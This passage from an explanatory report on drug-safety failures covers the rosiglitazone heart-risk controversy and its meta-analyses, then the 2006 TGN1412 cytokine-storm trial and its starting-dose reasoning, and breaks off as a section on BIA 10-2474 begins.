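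European regulators were more cautious than the FDA at first. They rejected the drug in 1999, authorized it in 2000, and asked for a long-term study of heart disease and death. GSK responded with a trial called RECORD. CNNMoney's *FDA gets grilled over Avandia 'failure'* (2007) reports that Waxman said at a hearing that the FDA "never required" a thorough study of the heart risk after approval. The FDA did warn about heart failure in 2001 and again in 2006.

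In 2004 GSK's advisers saw the results of a trial in patients who already had heart failure. Ten patients on rosiglitazone and five on placebo had problems caused by ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle that can cause anything from chest pain to a heart attack. The difference was not statistically significant and could easily have been chance. But one adviser was surprised that heart problems had increased even though blood sugar improved, which he had expected to help the heart. The FDA still thought the result important enough to add to the label.

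### GSK's own pooled analysis

GSK also pooled its trials. An analysis of 11,586 patients, finished in the autumn of 2005, gave a hazard ratio (a relative risk that accounts for when events happen) of 1.29 for ischemia, a 29% increase. By the summer of 2006, an analysis of 14,237 patients gave a ratio of 1.31. The Senate staff call both analyses "observational", which understates the strength of the evidence, because the patients came from randomized trials.

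The FDA received the larger analysis, covering 42 trials, in August 2006. On August 4, GSK asked the agency to add a warning about ischemia to the label, according to the medical magazine Patient Care (2007). The company reported ischemic events in 1.99% of patients on rosiglitazone and 1.51% of the others, or about five extra cases per 1,000 patients. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio was 1.01 to 1.70, so the result was barely statistically significant.

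The agency told the public nothing about this analysis for more than nine months. The FDA commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, told Congress that his staff had begun to re-analyse the data because GSK had also submitted a population-based study whose results conflicted with the pooled analysis. The re-analysis was reasonable, but the agency could have published both findings in the meantime and said that it was checking them.

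In June 2007 the FDA asked GSK and the makers of the similar drug pioglitazone (Actos) to add a boxed warning about heart failure. FDA safety reviewers had urged that step more than a year earlier, according to *F.D.A. Calls for New Warnings on Diabetes Drugs* (Harris, 2007).

### Nissen and Wolski's analysis

Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who had questioned rofecoxib at the FDA's 2001 meeting, began looking into rosiglitazone with the statistician Kathy Wolski. He asked GSK for patient-level data, but the company would provide it only if its own statistician did the analysis, and Nissen refused. In late April 2007 he and Wolski found summary results for the company's trials on a website that GSK had set up under a 2004 legal settlement over its antidepressant paroxetine. *The New England Journal of Medicine* published their analysis online on 21 May, and the FDA issued its first public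 alert about the pooled data the same day.

Nissen and Wolski screened 116 trials and kept those that lasted more than 24 weeks, had a randomized comparison group, and treated both groups for a similar time. Forty-eight qualified. They dropped six in which nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, which left 42 trials with 27,843 patients. Thirty-five of the 42 came from GSK's website, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal.

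| Outcome | Rosiglitazone (15,560 patients) | Comparison (12,283 patients) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| Cardiovascular death | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event (the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not) in the two groups. For rare events it is almost the same as a relative risk.

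Nissen and Wolski made their comparisons within each trial, as other pooled analyses do. The raw totals seem to contradict their result, since 0.55% of patients on rosiglitazone had heart attacks, compared with 0.59% of the others, which would make the drug slightly protective. These totals are misleading because the trials divided their patients unequally. In ADOPT, one of the largest and longest trials, 1,456 patients took rosiglitazone and 2,895 took older drugs, so the comparison group gained many patients whom doctors followed for years. Many of the short trials put more patients on rosiglitazone.

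They also checked whether the result could have arisen because the older diabetes drugs used as comparators had protected the heart, as Merck had claimed naproxen did. The odds ratio was similar when they compared rosiglitazone with placebo alone, so this explanation was unlikely.

Nissen and Wolski acknowledged several weaknesses in their paper. GSK had not designed the trials to study the heart. Only one trial, DREAM, described how a committee had judged possible heart attacks, and the definitions used in the others were unavailable. Nissen and Wolski did not know when each event had happened or whether the same patient had suffered both a heart attack and a cardiovascular death. They warned that reclassifying a few events could change the result. The published confidence interval implies that removing three or four of the 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone would have made the increase statistically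 insignificant.

GSK saw the paper before publication because a consultant reviewing it for the journal faxed it to the company. A GSK statistician found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings as presented". Moncef Slaoui, GSK's head of research, wrote to colleagues on 8 May that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all reached comparable estimates of the increase in ischemic events, from 30% to 43%. When the paper came out, GSK said it strongly disagreed with the conclusions.

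### Why the pooling method matters

Rare events make pooled results sensitive to choices that would hardly matter with common ones. Suppose there are 16 trials of a drug:

- one large trial, with 12 heart attacks among 1,000 patients on the drug and 10 among 1,000 controls;
- five small trials, each with one heart attack among 200 patients on the drug and none among 100 controls;
- ten small trials of the same size with no heart attacks at all.

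Nissen and Wolski used Peto's method, which compares the number of events on the drug with the number expected if the drug had no effect. Each of the five small trials had one heart attack, in a patient on the drug. Two-thirds of the patients in each took the drug, so the expected number is two-thirds and the excess is one-third. The large trial has an excess of one, so the total excess is 1 + 5 × ⅓ = 2.67. Dividing this by the sum of the variances, 6.55, gives 0.41 for the logarithm of the odds ratio, so the odds ratio is e^0.41, or about 1.5. Trials without events add nothing to the total excess or the sum of the variances.

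The other common approach takes a weighted average of the trials' separate odds ratios. This fails when one group has no events, because the calculation then divides by zero, so analysts usually add 0.5 to each cell of the trial's table. But if a trial with no events had 200 patients on the drug and 100 controls, this correction gives each group half a heart attack, which makes the risk on the drug look half as high. Each such trial then counts as weak evidence that the drug protects the heart. Scaling the correction to the size of each group removes this bias.

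| Method | Trials used | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Peto | 6 | 1.50 (0.70 to 3.23) |
| Add 0.5, leave out trials with no events | 6 | 1.28 (0.62 to 2.64) |
| Add 0.5, include trials with no events | 16 | 1.00 (0.54 to 1.88) |
| Correction scaled to group size, include trials with no events | 16 | 1.29 (0.67 to 2.47) |

The four estimates, all based on the same 27 heart attacks, range from no increase in risk to a 50% increase. Every interval includes both possibilities, so the intervals are a better guide to the evidence than any single estimate.

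The 54 real rosiglitazone trials that the FDA considered in 2010 had the same features. According to *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, 15 of them had no major cardiovascular event and another 21 had events in only one group. In two-thirds of the trials, a higher proportion of patients dropped out of the control group than the rosiglitazone group. If doctors stopped recording events when a patient left, heart attacks in the control group were counted over a shorter time, which would exaggerate the risk of rosiglitazone.

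Two critics, George Diamond and Sanjay Kaul, soon argued that results deserve confidence only when different methods agree, according to Cedars-Sinai's *Re-Analysis of Controversial Meta-Analysis Says Writing Off Rosiglitazone May Be Premature*. *Rosiglitazone*, by Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), made a similar point about sparse data in general. The review *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under some alternative corrections, but that all the pooled analyses of rosiglitazone leaned towards harm.

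Another group avoided much of the problem by pooling only four trials, with 14,291 patients. According to the review *Thiazolidinediones*, the group found a relative risk of 1.42 for heart attack (confidence interval 1.06 to 1.93) and 2.09 for heart failure, but no increase in cardiovascular deaths.

### The FDA's advisers in July 2007

The FDA held a joint meeting of two advisory committees on 30 July 2007. GlaxoSmithKline's briefing document, *Cardiovascular Safety of Rosiglitazone* (2007), remained confidential until one to three days before the meeting, which left outsiders little time to examine it.

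FDA staff were openly divided over rosiglitazone. Gerald Dal Pan, who ran the office that monitors drugs after approval, and David Graham, who had criticised the agency over rofecoxib, wanted it off the market. Robert Meyer, a senior drug-approval official, spoke of a "fundamental disagreement" about what the data showed, according to the Pink Sheet. FDA scientists also presented an estimate that the drug had caused about 83,000 extra heart attacks since 1999.

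Part of the case for withdrawal was that pioglitazone seemed safer. In PROactive, a large placebo-controlled trial, pioglitazone had reduced the combined rate of heart attack, stroke and death by 16%, but this was a secondary endpoint, and the result on the primary endpoint was not significant. No large trial had compared the two drugs directly. Nancy Geller, a statistician at the National Heart, Lung and Blood Institute, called the evidence for the comparison "pretty minimal". The FDA had asked for a pooled analysis of pioglitazone's trials, but it was not ready.

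The advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of ischemia, but recommended keeping it on sale with new warnings. U.S. prescriptions fell rapidly after the FDA added boxed warnings that year.

### RECORD

Only a large trial designed to count heart events could settle the matter, and GSK offered RECORD, which had begun in 2000 with 4,458 patients. All were already taking an older diabetes drug. Some added rosiglitazone, while the others took two older drugs together, metformin and a sulfonylurea. The main endpoint was hospitalization or death from cardiovascular causes.

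RECORD was a weak test for two reasons. First, GSK had expected 11% of patients to reach the main endpoint each year, but only about 3.5% did. With about a third of the expected events, the confidence interval was nearly twice as wide on a logarithmic scale as planned. GSK discussed this problem, along with the commercial threat from PROactive, in company documents from 2004 and 2005. Second, the trial was open-label, so doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone. A committee without that information judged possible events, but only those that doctors referred to it. If a doctor who trusted the drug dismissed a patient's chest pain, the committee never saw the case.

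GSK published interim results from its RECORD trial two weeks after Nissen and Wolski's paper. Rosiglitazone had more than doubled the risk of heart failure (hazard ratio 2.15, confidence interval 1.30 to 3.57), but the data were insufficient to show whether it caused heart attacks. The journal's editors had made the RECORD team remove or modify a claim that the trial contradicted Nissen and Wolski, because their estimate was well within the trial's wide confidence interval for heart attacks. Slaoui nevertheless told Congress that the results were "very reassuring".

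The final results came in 2009 and suggested no harm, with a hazard ratio of 0.93 for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke combined. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer, then went through the patients' case report forms. He reported in 2010 that the trial had failed to count some serious heart problems and that the errors favoured rosiglitazone. Few outsiders could have made that criticism, because it depended on records that only GSK and the FDA held.

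When the FDA's advisers met again in July 2010, the staff's 765-page briefing book contained no firm recommendation. Janet Woodcock, who headed the agency's drug centre, explained that there was "not complete unanimity within the FDA", as quoted in Scrip's *FDA briefing document for Avandia panel meeting reveals split within agency*. Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested* describes the open-label design as one of the concerns. Twelve of the 33 advisers, the largest single group, voted to withdraw the drug, but most of the others wanted to keep it with stronger warnings, restrictions or both.

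The FDA then had the Duke Clinical Research Institute judge RECORD's events again. Its experts, who did not know which drug each patient had taken, obtained a hazard ratio of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.17), close to the original 0.93. The Canadian study *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* describes the re-evaluation as confirming the first result.

Duke's work answers the charge that RECORD's committee misjudged the cases enough to change the overall result. It is less reassuring about events that doctors never recorded. The result also applies to the three outcomes combined, and a drug could raise the heart attack rate slightly without raising the total much.

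### Opposite decisions in 2010

In September 2010, European and American regulators made different decisions on largely the same evidence. The Europeans suspended rosiglitazone, and it never returned to that market. The FDA restricted it under a special safety programme that let patients get it only from specialty mail-order pharmacies. In 2013, after the Duke review, the agency decided the restrictions were no longer necessary and began to lift them.

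By then doctors had largely stopped prescribing the drug. They had alternatives, and few had reason to return to one that many countries had taken off the market.

### The 2020 reanalysis of patient-level data

In 2013 GSK launched a website through which independent researchers could apply for data on individual patients. Nissen had asked for such data in 2007. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used individual patient data from 33 eligible trials with 21,156 patients, then added summary results from 103 other trials.

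The evidence of harm was stronger for heart failure than for heart attacks. In the patient-level trials, rosiglitazone raised the odds of heart failure by 54% (odds ratio 1.54, interval 1.14 to 2.09). For heart attacks the odds ratio was 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51), and adding the summary data lowered it to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35). These main estimates left out RECORD because it included a period of observation after the trial. Adding it strengthened the heart failure finding and moved the heart attack estimate closer to no effect.

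In the RECORD trial alone, Wallach and colleagues counted 119 cases of heart failure on rosiglitazone and 61 in the comparison group. Heart attacks differed much less, at 167 and 158. The drug's effect on heart failure was large enough to show up with every method they tried.

The choice of statistical method did affect the result for heart attacks. Using the same trials with patient-level data, Peto's method gave an odds ratio of 1.30 (1.02 to 1.67), which is statistically significant, while the researchers' preferred method gave the 1.17 quoted above, which is not. Including the trials with no heart attacks hardly changed that estimate. For cardiovascular deaths, which were much rarer, including trials with no such deaths changed the odds ratio from 1.15 to 0.95.

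The patient-level files were also more complete than GSK's summaries. Wallach and colleagues could compare the two sources for 29 trials. In the patient files, they found more heart attacks in 26 of those trials and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five. An outsider working from published totals in 2007 was therefore missing events, although adding the missing heart attacks did not make the drug look worse.

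The 2020 paper also has limits. The researchers identified heart attacks from lists of reported side effects instead of medical records, and most of the trials had gaps in their follow-up or did not describe it clearly. Trials conducted after 2007 may have enrolled healthier patients because of the publicity, which would reduce any measured effect.

### Did regulators miss a harm or overreact to a weak signal?

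Critics of the regulators can start with heart failure, which rosiglitazone did cause. The FDA warned about it in 2001 but did not ask for its strongest warning until 2007, though its own safety reviewers had asked for it sooner. On heart attacks, critics can say that the agency approved a lifelong treatment on blood sugar alone, received Buse's warnings in the drug's first year, and still did not require a trial that could test them. When GSK's analysis arrived in 2006, the FDA kept it from doctors until the day two outsiders published the same finding from summaries on a website. Patients could have switched to other drugs in the meantime, and because there was no evidence that rosiglitazone prevented heart attacks, even a modest suspicion that it caused them was a reason to switch.

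GSK argues the opposite in *GSK rejects conclusions of Senate Committee on Finance Staff Report on Avandia*, accusing the Senate staff of choosing documents selectively and ignoring more rigorous evidence. The estimated increase in heart attacks did shrink as data accumulated, from 43% in 2007 to 28% in Nissen's 2010 update and between 9% and 17% in Wallach and colleagues' main results. RECORD, despite its faults, found no increase in the combined outcome, and the Duke review reached the same result. Regulators had also restricted or suspended a drug that worked well for some patients. Von Eschenbach had warned that patients who switched might not control their blood sugar as well and that the alternatives had their own risks.

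Estimates of the toll, such as the figure of 83,000 extra heart attacks, are proportional to the assumed increase in risk. A 9% increase would give about a fifth as many extra heart attacks as a 43% increase, and a zero increase, which the 2020 data also allow, would give none.

The evidence supports the critics on heart failure and on the FDA's silence in 2006 and 2007. It does not show that the agency missed a large increase in heart attacks. The European suspension is defensible if manufacturers must show that a diabetes drug is safe for the heart, but excessive if critics must first show that it is dangerous. In 2008 the FDA moved towards the first standard by issuing guidance that required sponsors of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large increase in cardiovascular risk before approval.

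## TGN1412: a dose that was safe in monkeys but not in people, 2006

Six healthy men became critically ill within a day of receiving their first dose of TGN1412 on 13 March 2006. Chance could not explain this, whereas rofecoxib and rosiglitazone had caused harm slowly, in patients who might have had heart attacks anyway. People asked how a dose 500 times smaller than one monkeys had tolerated could do this, and why all six men had received it before anyone knew how it affected the first.

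TeGenero, a small German company, owned the drug. It hired Parexel, a contract research firm, to run the trial in a unit that Parexel leased at Northwick Park Hospital in London.

### How the antibody was meant to work

T cells are white blood cells that organise and carry out immune attacks. *Costimulation manipulation* (2006), a commentary in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, explains that a T cell needs two signals to activate, both from another immune cell. The first is a protein fragment, called an antigen, that fits the T cell receptor. The second goes through a different receptor, CD28, and requiring it helps stop T cells from attacking the body's own tissue.

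Ordinary antibodies against CD28 can supply the second signal, but they activate only T cells that are also receiving the first. TGN1412 was a "superagonist", meaning it could activate T cells through CD28 alone, whatever antigen the cells recognised.

TeGenero wanted this effect because some T cells, called regulatory T cells, restrain the others. In rodents, antibodies of this kind mainly increased the number of regulatory cells and relieved autoimmune disease. The company hoped to treat rheumatoid arthritis and possibly a type of leukaemia.

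It was surprising that the drug favoured regulatory cells, because most T cells carry CD28. In a chapter of the Royal Statistical Society report, the immunologist Peter Lachmann describes how the antibody's developers explained this. The drug first stimulates all T cells with CD28, and the ordinary ones release a signalling protein called interleukin-2. Regulatory cells have an extra receptor for interleukin-2, so they multiply strongly and bring the ordinary cells under control. Lachmann thought this account should have suggested caution, because it relied on a balance between two groups of cells that might differ between species or even between people. If the regulatory cells did not gain control, the other T cells could release large amounts of cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. An extreme release, called a cytokine storm, can damage several organs at once.

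### What the MHRA saw and approved

Three assessors at the MHRA, the British regulator, reviewed the application, covering manufacturing quality, animal and laboratory safety, and the medical plan. The safety assessor understood how new the drug was and called it the first "universal T-cell growth factor" suitable for treatment. The assessor also noticed that TGN1412 was less active in rhesus monkeys than a sister antibody and suggested that the two might bind differently.

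TeGenero relied mainly on another species, the cynomolgus macaque, whose CD28 seemed to react more strongly with the drug. None of these animals looked ill at doses up to 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, but two cytokines in their blood, interleukin-5 and interleukin-6, rose about 9-fold at 5 mg/kg and 18-fold at 50 mg/kg. Two others that are important in inflammation, TNF-alpha and interferon-gamma, did not rise, and the company did not think the findings mattered much.

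The investigator's brochure mentioned a possible cytokine storm. An older antibody, OKT3, which binds to another part of the T cell, had caused such storms in patients. The brochure called for "appropriate counter-measures" but did not list any.

According to the Royal Statistical Society, the medical assessor followed the company's protocol "rather uncritically". The assessor did not ask why the trial would use healthy people, how long staff would wait between volunteers, or how quickly laboratory results would come back. The assessor's report did not specifically discuss a cytokine storm. It described the balance of risk and benefit as favourable, although healthy volunteers could gain no medical benefit.

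### The starting dose, worked out from monkeys

The usual way to choose a first human dose in 2006 was to start from the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL) in animals. The FDA's published method has four steps, which for TGN1412 give these numbers:

1. Take the NOAEL in the most relevant species. For TGN1412 this was 50 mg/kg in cynomolgus macaques.
2. Convert it to a human equivalent. Small animals tend to clear drugs faster for their weight, so the method scales by body surface area. For this macaque it divides by about 3.1, which gives 16 mg/kg.
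3. Divide by a safety factor, normally 10, in case people are more sensitive than the animals. This gives 1.6 mg/kg.
4. Go lower if there is a reason to. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, another 16 times lower.

The chosen dose was 1/160 of the human equivalent of the NOAEL, which looked cautious by the standards of the time. But steps 2 and 3 only rescale the monkey result, so they are useful only if the drug acts in roughly the same way in monkeys and people. The NOAEL also depends on what counts as an adverse effect. A review, *TGN1412*, argues that the cytokine release in the monkeys, though slight, should have prompted more caution.

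### The starting dose, worked out from human receptors

The alternative is the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), which counts any effect in people, whether harmful or not. Scientists estimate it from tests on human cells and from how tightly the drug binds to its target. One common calculation is receptor occupancy, the share of target receptors that have drug attached:

occupancy = *C* ÷ (*C* + *K*d)

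*C* is the drug concentration, and *K*d, the dissociation constant, is the concentration at which the drug occupies half the receptors. A lower *K*d means tighter binding.

A 70 kg man who receives 0.1 mg/kg gets 7 mg of the antibody. In about 2.5 litres of plasma, the liquid part of blood, that makes 2.8 mg per litre. An antibody weighs about 150,000 grams per mole, so this is about 18.7 nanomoles per litre (nM). Lachmann found no measurement of how strongly TGN1412 bound to CD28 in either species, but later calculations have used a *K*d of about 2 nM. With that value, the first dose, which should have had little effect, would have occupied 18.7 ÷ (18.7 + 2), or about 90%, of the CD28 that the drug could reach in the blood.

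Suppose instead that the first dose should occupy only 10% of the receptors, a cautious limit for a drug that activates its target. The concentration would have to be *K*d ÷ 9, or 0.22 nM, which corresponds to about 0.0012 mg/kg. The table gives the estimated occupancy at each dose, assuming that the antibody binds equally well in monkeys and people.

| Dose | mg/kg | CD28 occupied |
|---|---|---|
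| Monkey NOAEL | 50 | More than 99.9% |
| Human equivalent of the NOAEL | 16 | 99.9% |
| After the tenfold safety factor | 1.6 | 99% |
| Dose given on 13 March 2006 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Dose for 10% occupancy | 0.0012 | 10% |

The two methods give starting doses more than 1,000 times apart, and the dose the men received was about 80 times higher than the receptor method would allow. Cutting the dose 500-fold lowered receptor occupancy only from almost 100% to 90%. The result does not depend much on the exact *K*d. If the antibody bound five times more weakly, 0.1 mg/kg would still occupy 65% of the receptors and be about 17 times too high.

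Lachmann doubted that a better dose conversion between species could explain the whole difference, because the monkeys had also stayed well at doses that filled their receptors. That is a good reason to look for a biological difference between the species, but nobody needed to know what the difference was to do the receptor calculation. Researchers later gave volunteers in Russia the same antibody, renamed TAB08, at doses from 0.0001 to 0.007 mg/kg, and it did not cause a cytokine storm.

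### 13 March 2006

Parexel's staff began the first infusion at 08:00 and started another every ten minutes. The second and eighth men received a placebo. The last of the six men given the drug received it at 09:00. Each infusion took three to six minutes, whereas an industry task force later recommended at least an hour for a first intravenous dose.

The doctors who treated the men in intensive care reported in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) that five of the six developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. Even if the first man's headache had started after 50 minutes, at 08:50, four men would already have received the drug and the fifth would have been due to receive it.

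The men developed back pain, shivering, vomiting and diarrhoea, then fevers of up to 40°C. Their blood pressure dropped after about four hours. Their median level of TNF-alpha, a cytokine that had not risen in the monkeys, rose from 2.8 picograms per millilitre before the infusion to about 1,760 after one hour and 4,700 after four. By eight hours they had lost about 97% of their lymphocytes, the group of white cells that includes T cells. Under the protocol, the blood samples went to an outside laboratory, so the staff did not have those results while the men were getting worse. The men first received steroids, which suppress inflammation, more than five hours after the infusion.

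One man's lungs began to fail, and he went into intensive care 12 hours after his infusion. Doctors feared the others would also deteriorate and moved them there about four hours later. All six had lung damage, failing kidneys and abnormal clotting, and all needed a machine to filter their blood. Two needed ventilators, and one of them spent 21 days in intensive care and had dead tissue on his fingers and toes. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006) mentions amputations of fingers and toes. All six men survived, but five had trouble concentrating and finding words in the following weeks.

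### Why the monkeys stayed well

The MHRA tested the same batch of the drug and found no contamination or manufacturing error. It also found that Parexel had given the doses correctly.

Scientists at the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), the British laboratory that tests biological medicines, then tried to reproduce the reaction, at first without success. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that TGN1412 did not make human blood samples release large amounts of cytokines or make lymphocytes multiply. The scientists succeeded when they fixed the antibody to a surface instead of leaving it loose in the fluid. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* reports that human white cells exposed to the fixed antibody released large amounts of cytokines and multiplied rapidly.

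Fixing the antibody probably imitates what happens in the body, where other cells can bind its tail, the Fc region, while its arms bind CD28. *Living in LALA land?*, a later review of antibody design, argues that researchers underestimated the role of these other cells. The failed experiments also show a weakness in the MABEL approach. If TeGenero had looked for the lowest active dose by adding the antibody to human blood in a tube, it might have found no effect and concluded that even a high dose was safe. Using the receptor calculation would have avoided this mistake, since it assumes that binding matters.

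It was still unclear why the antibody had not harmed the monkeys. One theory was that their CD28 differed slightly from the human version, but *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reported evidence against it in 2008. Sequencing the CD28 gene from 25 monkeys showed that the part of the receptor outside the cell was identical to the human one. The antibody also bound similarly to T cells from monkeys and people, but in monkey T cells it did not trigger the calcium signal that normally accompanies activation.

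Eastwood and colleagues at NIBSC reported a better explanation in 2010. A review of animal research, *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, attributes the cytokine storm to CD4+ effector memory T cells, which have responded to an antigen before and can release cytokines quickly. These cells carry CD28 in people but not in the macaque species used to test TGN1412, so the antibody could not activate them in the monkeys. The monkey study therefore could not have detected this harm at any dose, and raising the dose from 5 to 50 mg/kg added very little reassurance.

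Rodent tests were misleading for a different reason. In rats studied by Müller, van den Brandt and colleagues, a CD28 superagonist strongly activated T cells without causing a comparable cytokine storm, and a second wave of activation followed in regulatory T cells. Laboratory rodents also live in clean cages and are exposed to few infections, so they probably have few memory T cells of the dangerous kind.

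### The Expert Scientific Group

In April 2006 the British government appointed an Expert Scientific Group, chaired by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to learn from the trial. *Further lessons from the TGN1412 tragedy*, an article in the *BMJ*, reports that medical journals had called for an inquiry independent of the MHRA, the agency that had approved the trial. Duff's group was separate from the MHRA, but he also chaired the Commission on Human Medicines, which advises the government on drugs.

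The group published an interim report in July and a final one in December. It concluded that TeGenero's animal and laboratory studies had met the regulatory requirements but failed to predict a safe dose. It found no evidence that the reaction came from anything except the drug acting on its intended target, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. The usual search for unexpected toxicity in animal organs was therefore misdirected, because the drug's intended effect was the dangerous one.

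The group made 22 recommendations, mainly for first trials of higher-risk drugs. The most important were:

- Regulators should get advice from independent experts before approving a trial of a high-risk substance, and sponsors should talk to the regulator earlier.
- Sponsors should consider the MABEL when choosing the first dose.
- One person should receive the first dose, and staff should leave enough time for a reaction before treating anyone else.
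- Where a drug acts on the immune system, it may be better to test it first in patients who have the disease.
- Companies and regulators should share safety information, including results from unpublished trials.

The last of these addressed a problem that no single reviewer could solve. A company that abandons a drug after a bad reaction has little reason to publish the result, so another company may test a similar drug without knowing about it. Even the regulator could not easily study its own records. When the Royal Statistical Society asked the MHRA for the designs of recent first-in-human trials and the serious reactions in them, the agency first refused because of the cost. Its trial and reaction databases had no common identifiers.

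Industry accepted much of the report, and its own task force had proposed the MABEL approach. But in PharmaTimes's *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*, Colin Dollery, who co-chaired the task force, said that existing guidance already covered every major safety issue and pointed to tens of thousands of trials without a major incident. That record mostly reflects ordinary chemical drugs. In the 30 months to October 2006, the MHRA approved only 17 first-in-human trials of biological drugs in healthy volunteers, and one of them injured everyone who received the drug.

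Another objection came from a critic quoted in Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials*, who said the group had concentrated on the science instead of the conduct of the trial, which still needed investigating.

### The Royal Statistical Society's criticism

The Society's working party was harsher about the design, concluding that the trial was "not suited for testing safety", although that was its stated purpose.

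The main fault was the ten-minute interval. The Society explains why using two imaginary researchers, Smith and Jones. Jones is certain that a drug carries a 0.9% risk of a serious reaction. Smith thinks there is a 99% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 1% chance that it is 80%. Smith's overall estimate for the first volunteer is also about 0.9% (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8).

After one bad reaction, the two researchers disagree about the next volunteer's risk. Jones still puts it at 0.9%. Smith takes the reaction as strong evidence that the drug is dangerous, raises the chance of that from 1% to 89%, and puts the next volunteer's risk at about 71%.

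If six people take the drug at once, the expected number harmed is about 0.054 by both researchers' estimates. If they take it one at a time and the trial stops after the first reaction, Jones's figure hardly changes, at 0.053, but Smith's falls 70%, to about 0.016. Waiting between doses therefore matters most when the danger is unlikely but would affect nearly everyone, as with a new drug that activates the immune system without its usual controls.

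The Society also criticised the split of six men on the drug and two on placebo. If analysts compare only people treated on the same day, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/6 + 1/2, or 2/3. Three people on the drug and three on placebo give the same value, 1/3 + 1/3, with half as many people exposed to the drug. TeGenero planned to combine the placebo results from all the dose groups, which would have improved the precision. But the full set of results would not have been available until the trial ended, too late to help anyone decide whether to raise the dose.

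The design was common, however. In the controlled first-in-human trials that the MHRA had approved for healthy volunteers, the median first group had eight people, six of them on the drug. European regulators had published two mock applications to show companies what they expected, and neither specified how long to wait between dosing one volunteer and the next. The TGN1412 protocol seems to have met those standards, so stricter enforcement of the existing rules would probably not have stopped the trial.

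### What was foreseeable, and by whom

In 2006, nobody had identified the importance of the missing CD28 on macaque memory cells, so nobody could have cited it. Lachmann thought more experiments with human cells might have given a warning, but he was not certain, and NIBSC's early failures support his doubt. The severity of the reaction was also hard to predict, although the possibility of a cytokine storm was foreseeable.

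TeGenero had the most information. It had designed the drug to remove a normal control on T cells, knew about OKT3, had seen cytokines rise in its monkeys and had written about a possible cytokine storm in its brochure. These were strong reasons to start with a much lower dose and a single volunteer, and neither step required a scientific discovery.

The MHRA had the same brochure and an assessor who recognised that this was a new kind of drug. In November 2005, a month before TeGenero applied, the Academy of Medical Sciences also published a more general warning. Its report said that most monoclonal antibodies are so specific to their human targets that they may have little effect in the animals used for safety tests. Several MHRA staff had contributed to the report in a personal capacity. A standard textbook published that year also discussed group size and the interval between doses. The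 agency's usual practice did not require such an interval, but the medical assessor could still have asked for one.

The ethics committee knew less about the science than the MHRA and could leave safety to it. The committee asked for an immunologist's opinion and received three letters. Only the one on TeGenero's headed paper directly discussed the design, and it described the risk of a cytokine reaction as low but impossible to exclude.

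The volunteers had the least information. The December draft of their information sheet used the term "cytokine release", but the simplified version of 9 February 2006 did not. The men read instead that the study might involve unforeseen risks, although TeGenero had foreseen the risk of cytokine release.

### The European guideline of 2007

The European Medicines Agency adopted a guideline on first-in-human trials in July 2007, and it took effect that September. It asked sponsors to decide, case by case, whether a drug was "high-risk", meaning that there was reason to fear serious reactions in the first trial. That concern could come from what was known, or not known, about any of three things:

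- how the drug works, for example whether it sets off a chain of effects that the body cannot easily stop;
- the nature of its target, including how widely it occurs in the body and how well scientists understand it;
- whether animals are a relevant guide to its effects in people.

TGN1412 would have raised concern on all three. It activated cells that go on to stimulate others, its target is on most T cells, and the animal results depended on a cross-species comparison that nobody had properly tested.

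For a high-risk drug, the guideline recommended calculating starting doses from both the MABEL and the NOAEL, and using the lower one unless the sponsor could justify another choice. It also advised dosing one person first and waiting a suitable time before dosing the next. Following this advice with TGN1412 would probably have cut the starting dose about a hundredfold and limited the first exposure to one man.

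The classification was the weak point, because the sponsor made the first judgment and the extra precautions largely depended on it. A drug whose target seemed familiar and whose animal tests seemed relevant could be treated as ordinary, as BIA 10-2474 was in 2015.

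## BIA 10-2474: a death during dose escalation, 2015 to 2017

In January 2016 a healthy man died in Rennes after taking five daily doses of BIA 10-2474, an experimental painkiller. The sponsor, the Portuguese company Bial, had hired Biotrial, a French contract research firm, to run the drug's first trial in people. Bial had started with a tiny dose, unlike TeGenero with TGN1412, and 84 people had taken the drug by the end of 2015 without a serious reaction. Then Bial and Biotrial raised the daily dose from 20 mg to 50 mg. Of the six people who took the 50 mg dose, five fell ill and four had visible damage on brain scans.

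Most of the scientific evidence comes from ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016), in which twelve experts tried to explain the injuries. *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), by two government inspectors, examines whether ANSM and the companies followed the rules. The inspectors point out that the committee was not asked to review ANSM's decision to authorise the trial, because some committee members regularly worked with ANSM.

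### A weak and unselective drug

BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH (fatty acid amide hydrolase), an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Companies hoped that raising anandamide would relieve pain, anxiety and other conditions, and had already developed more than ten FAAH inhibitors. None had reached the market, often because they did not work well enough, but none was known to have caused brain damage like that in Rennes.

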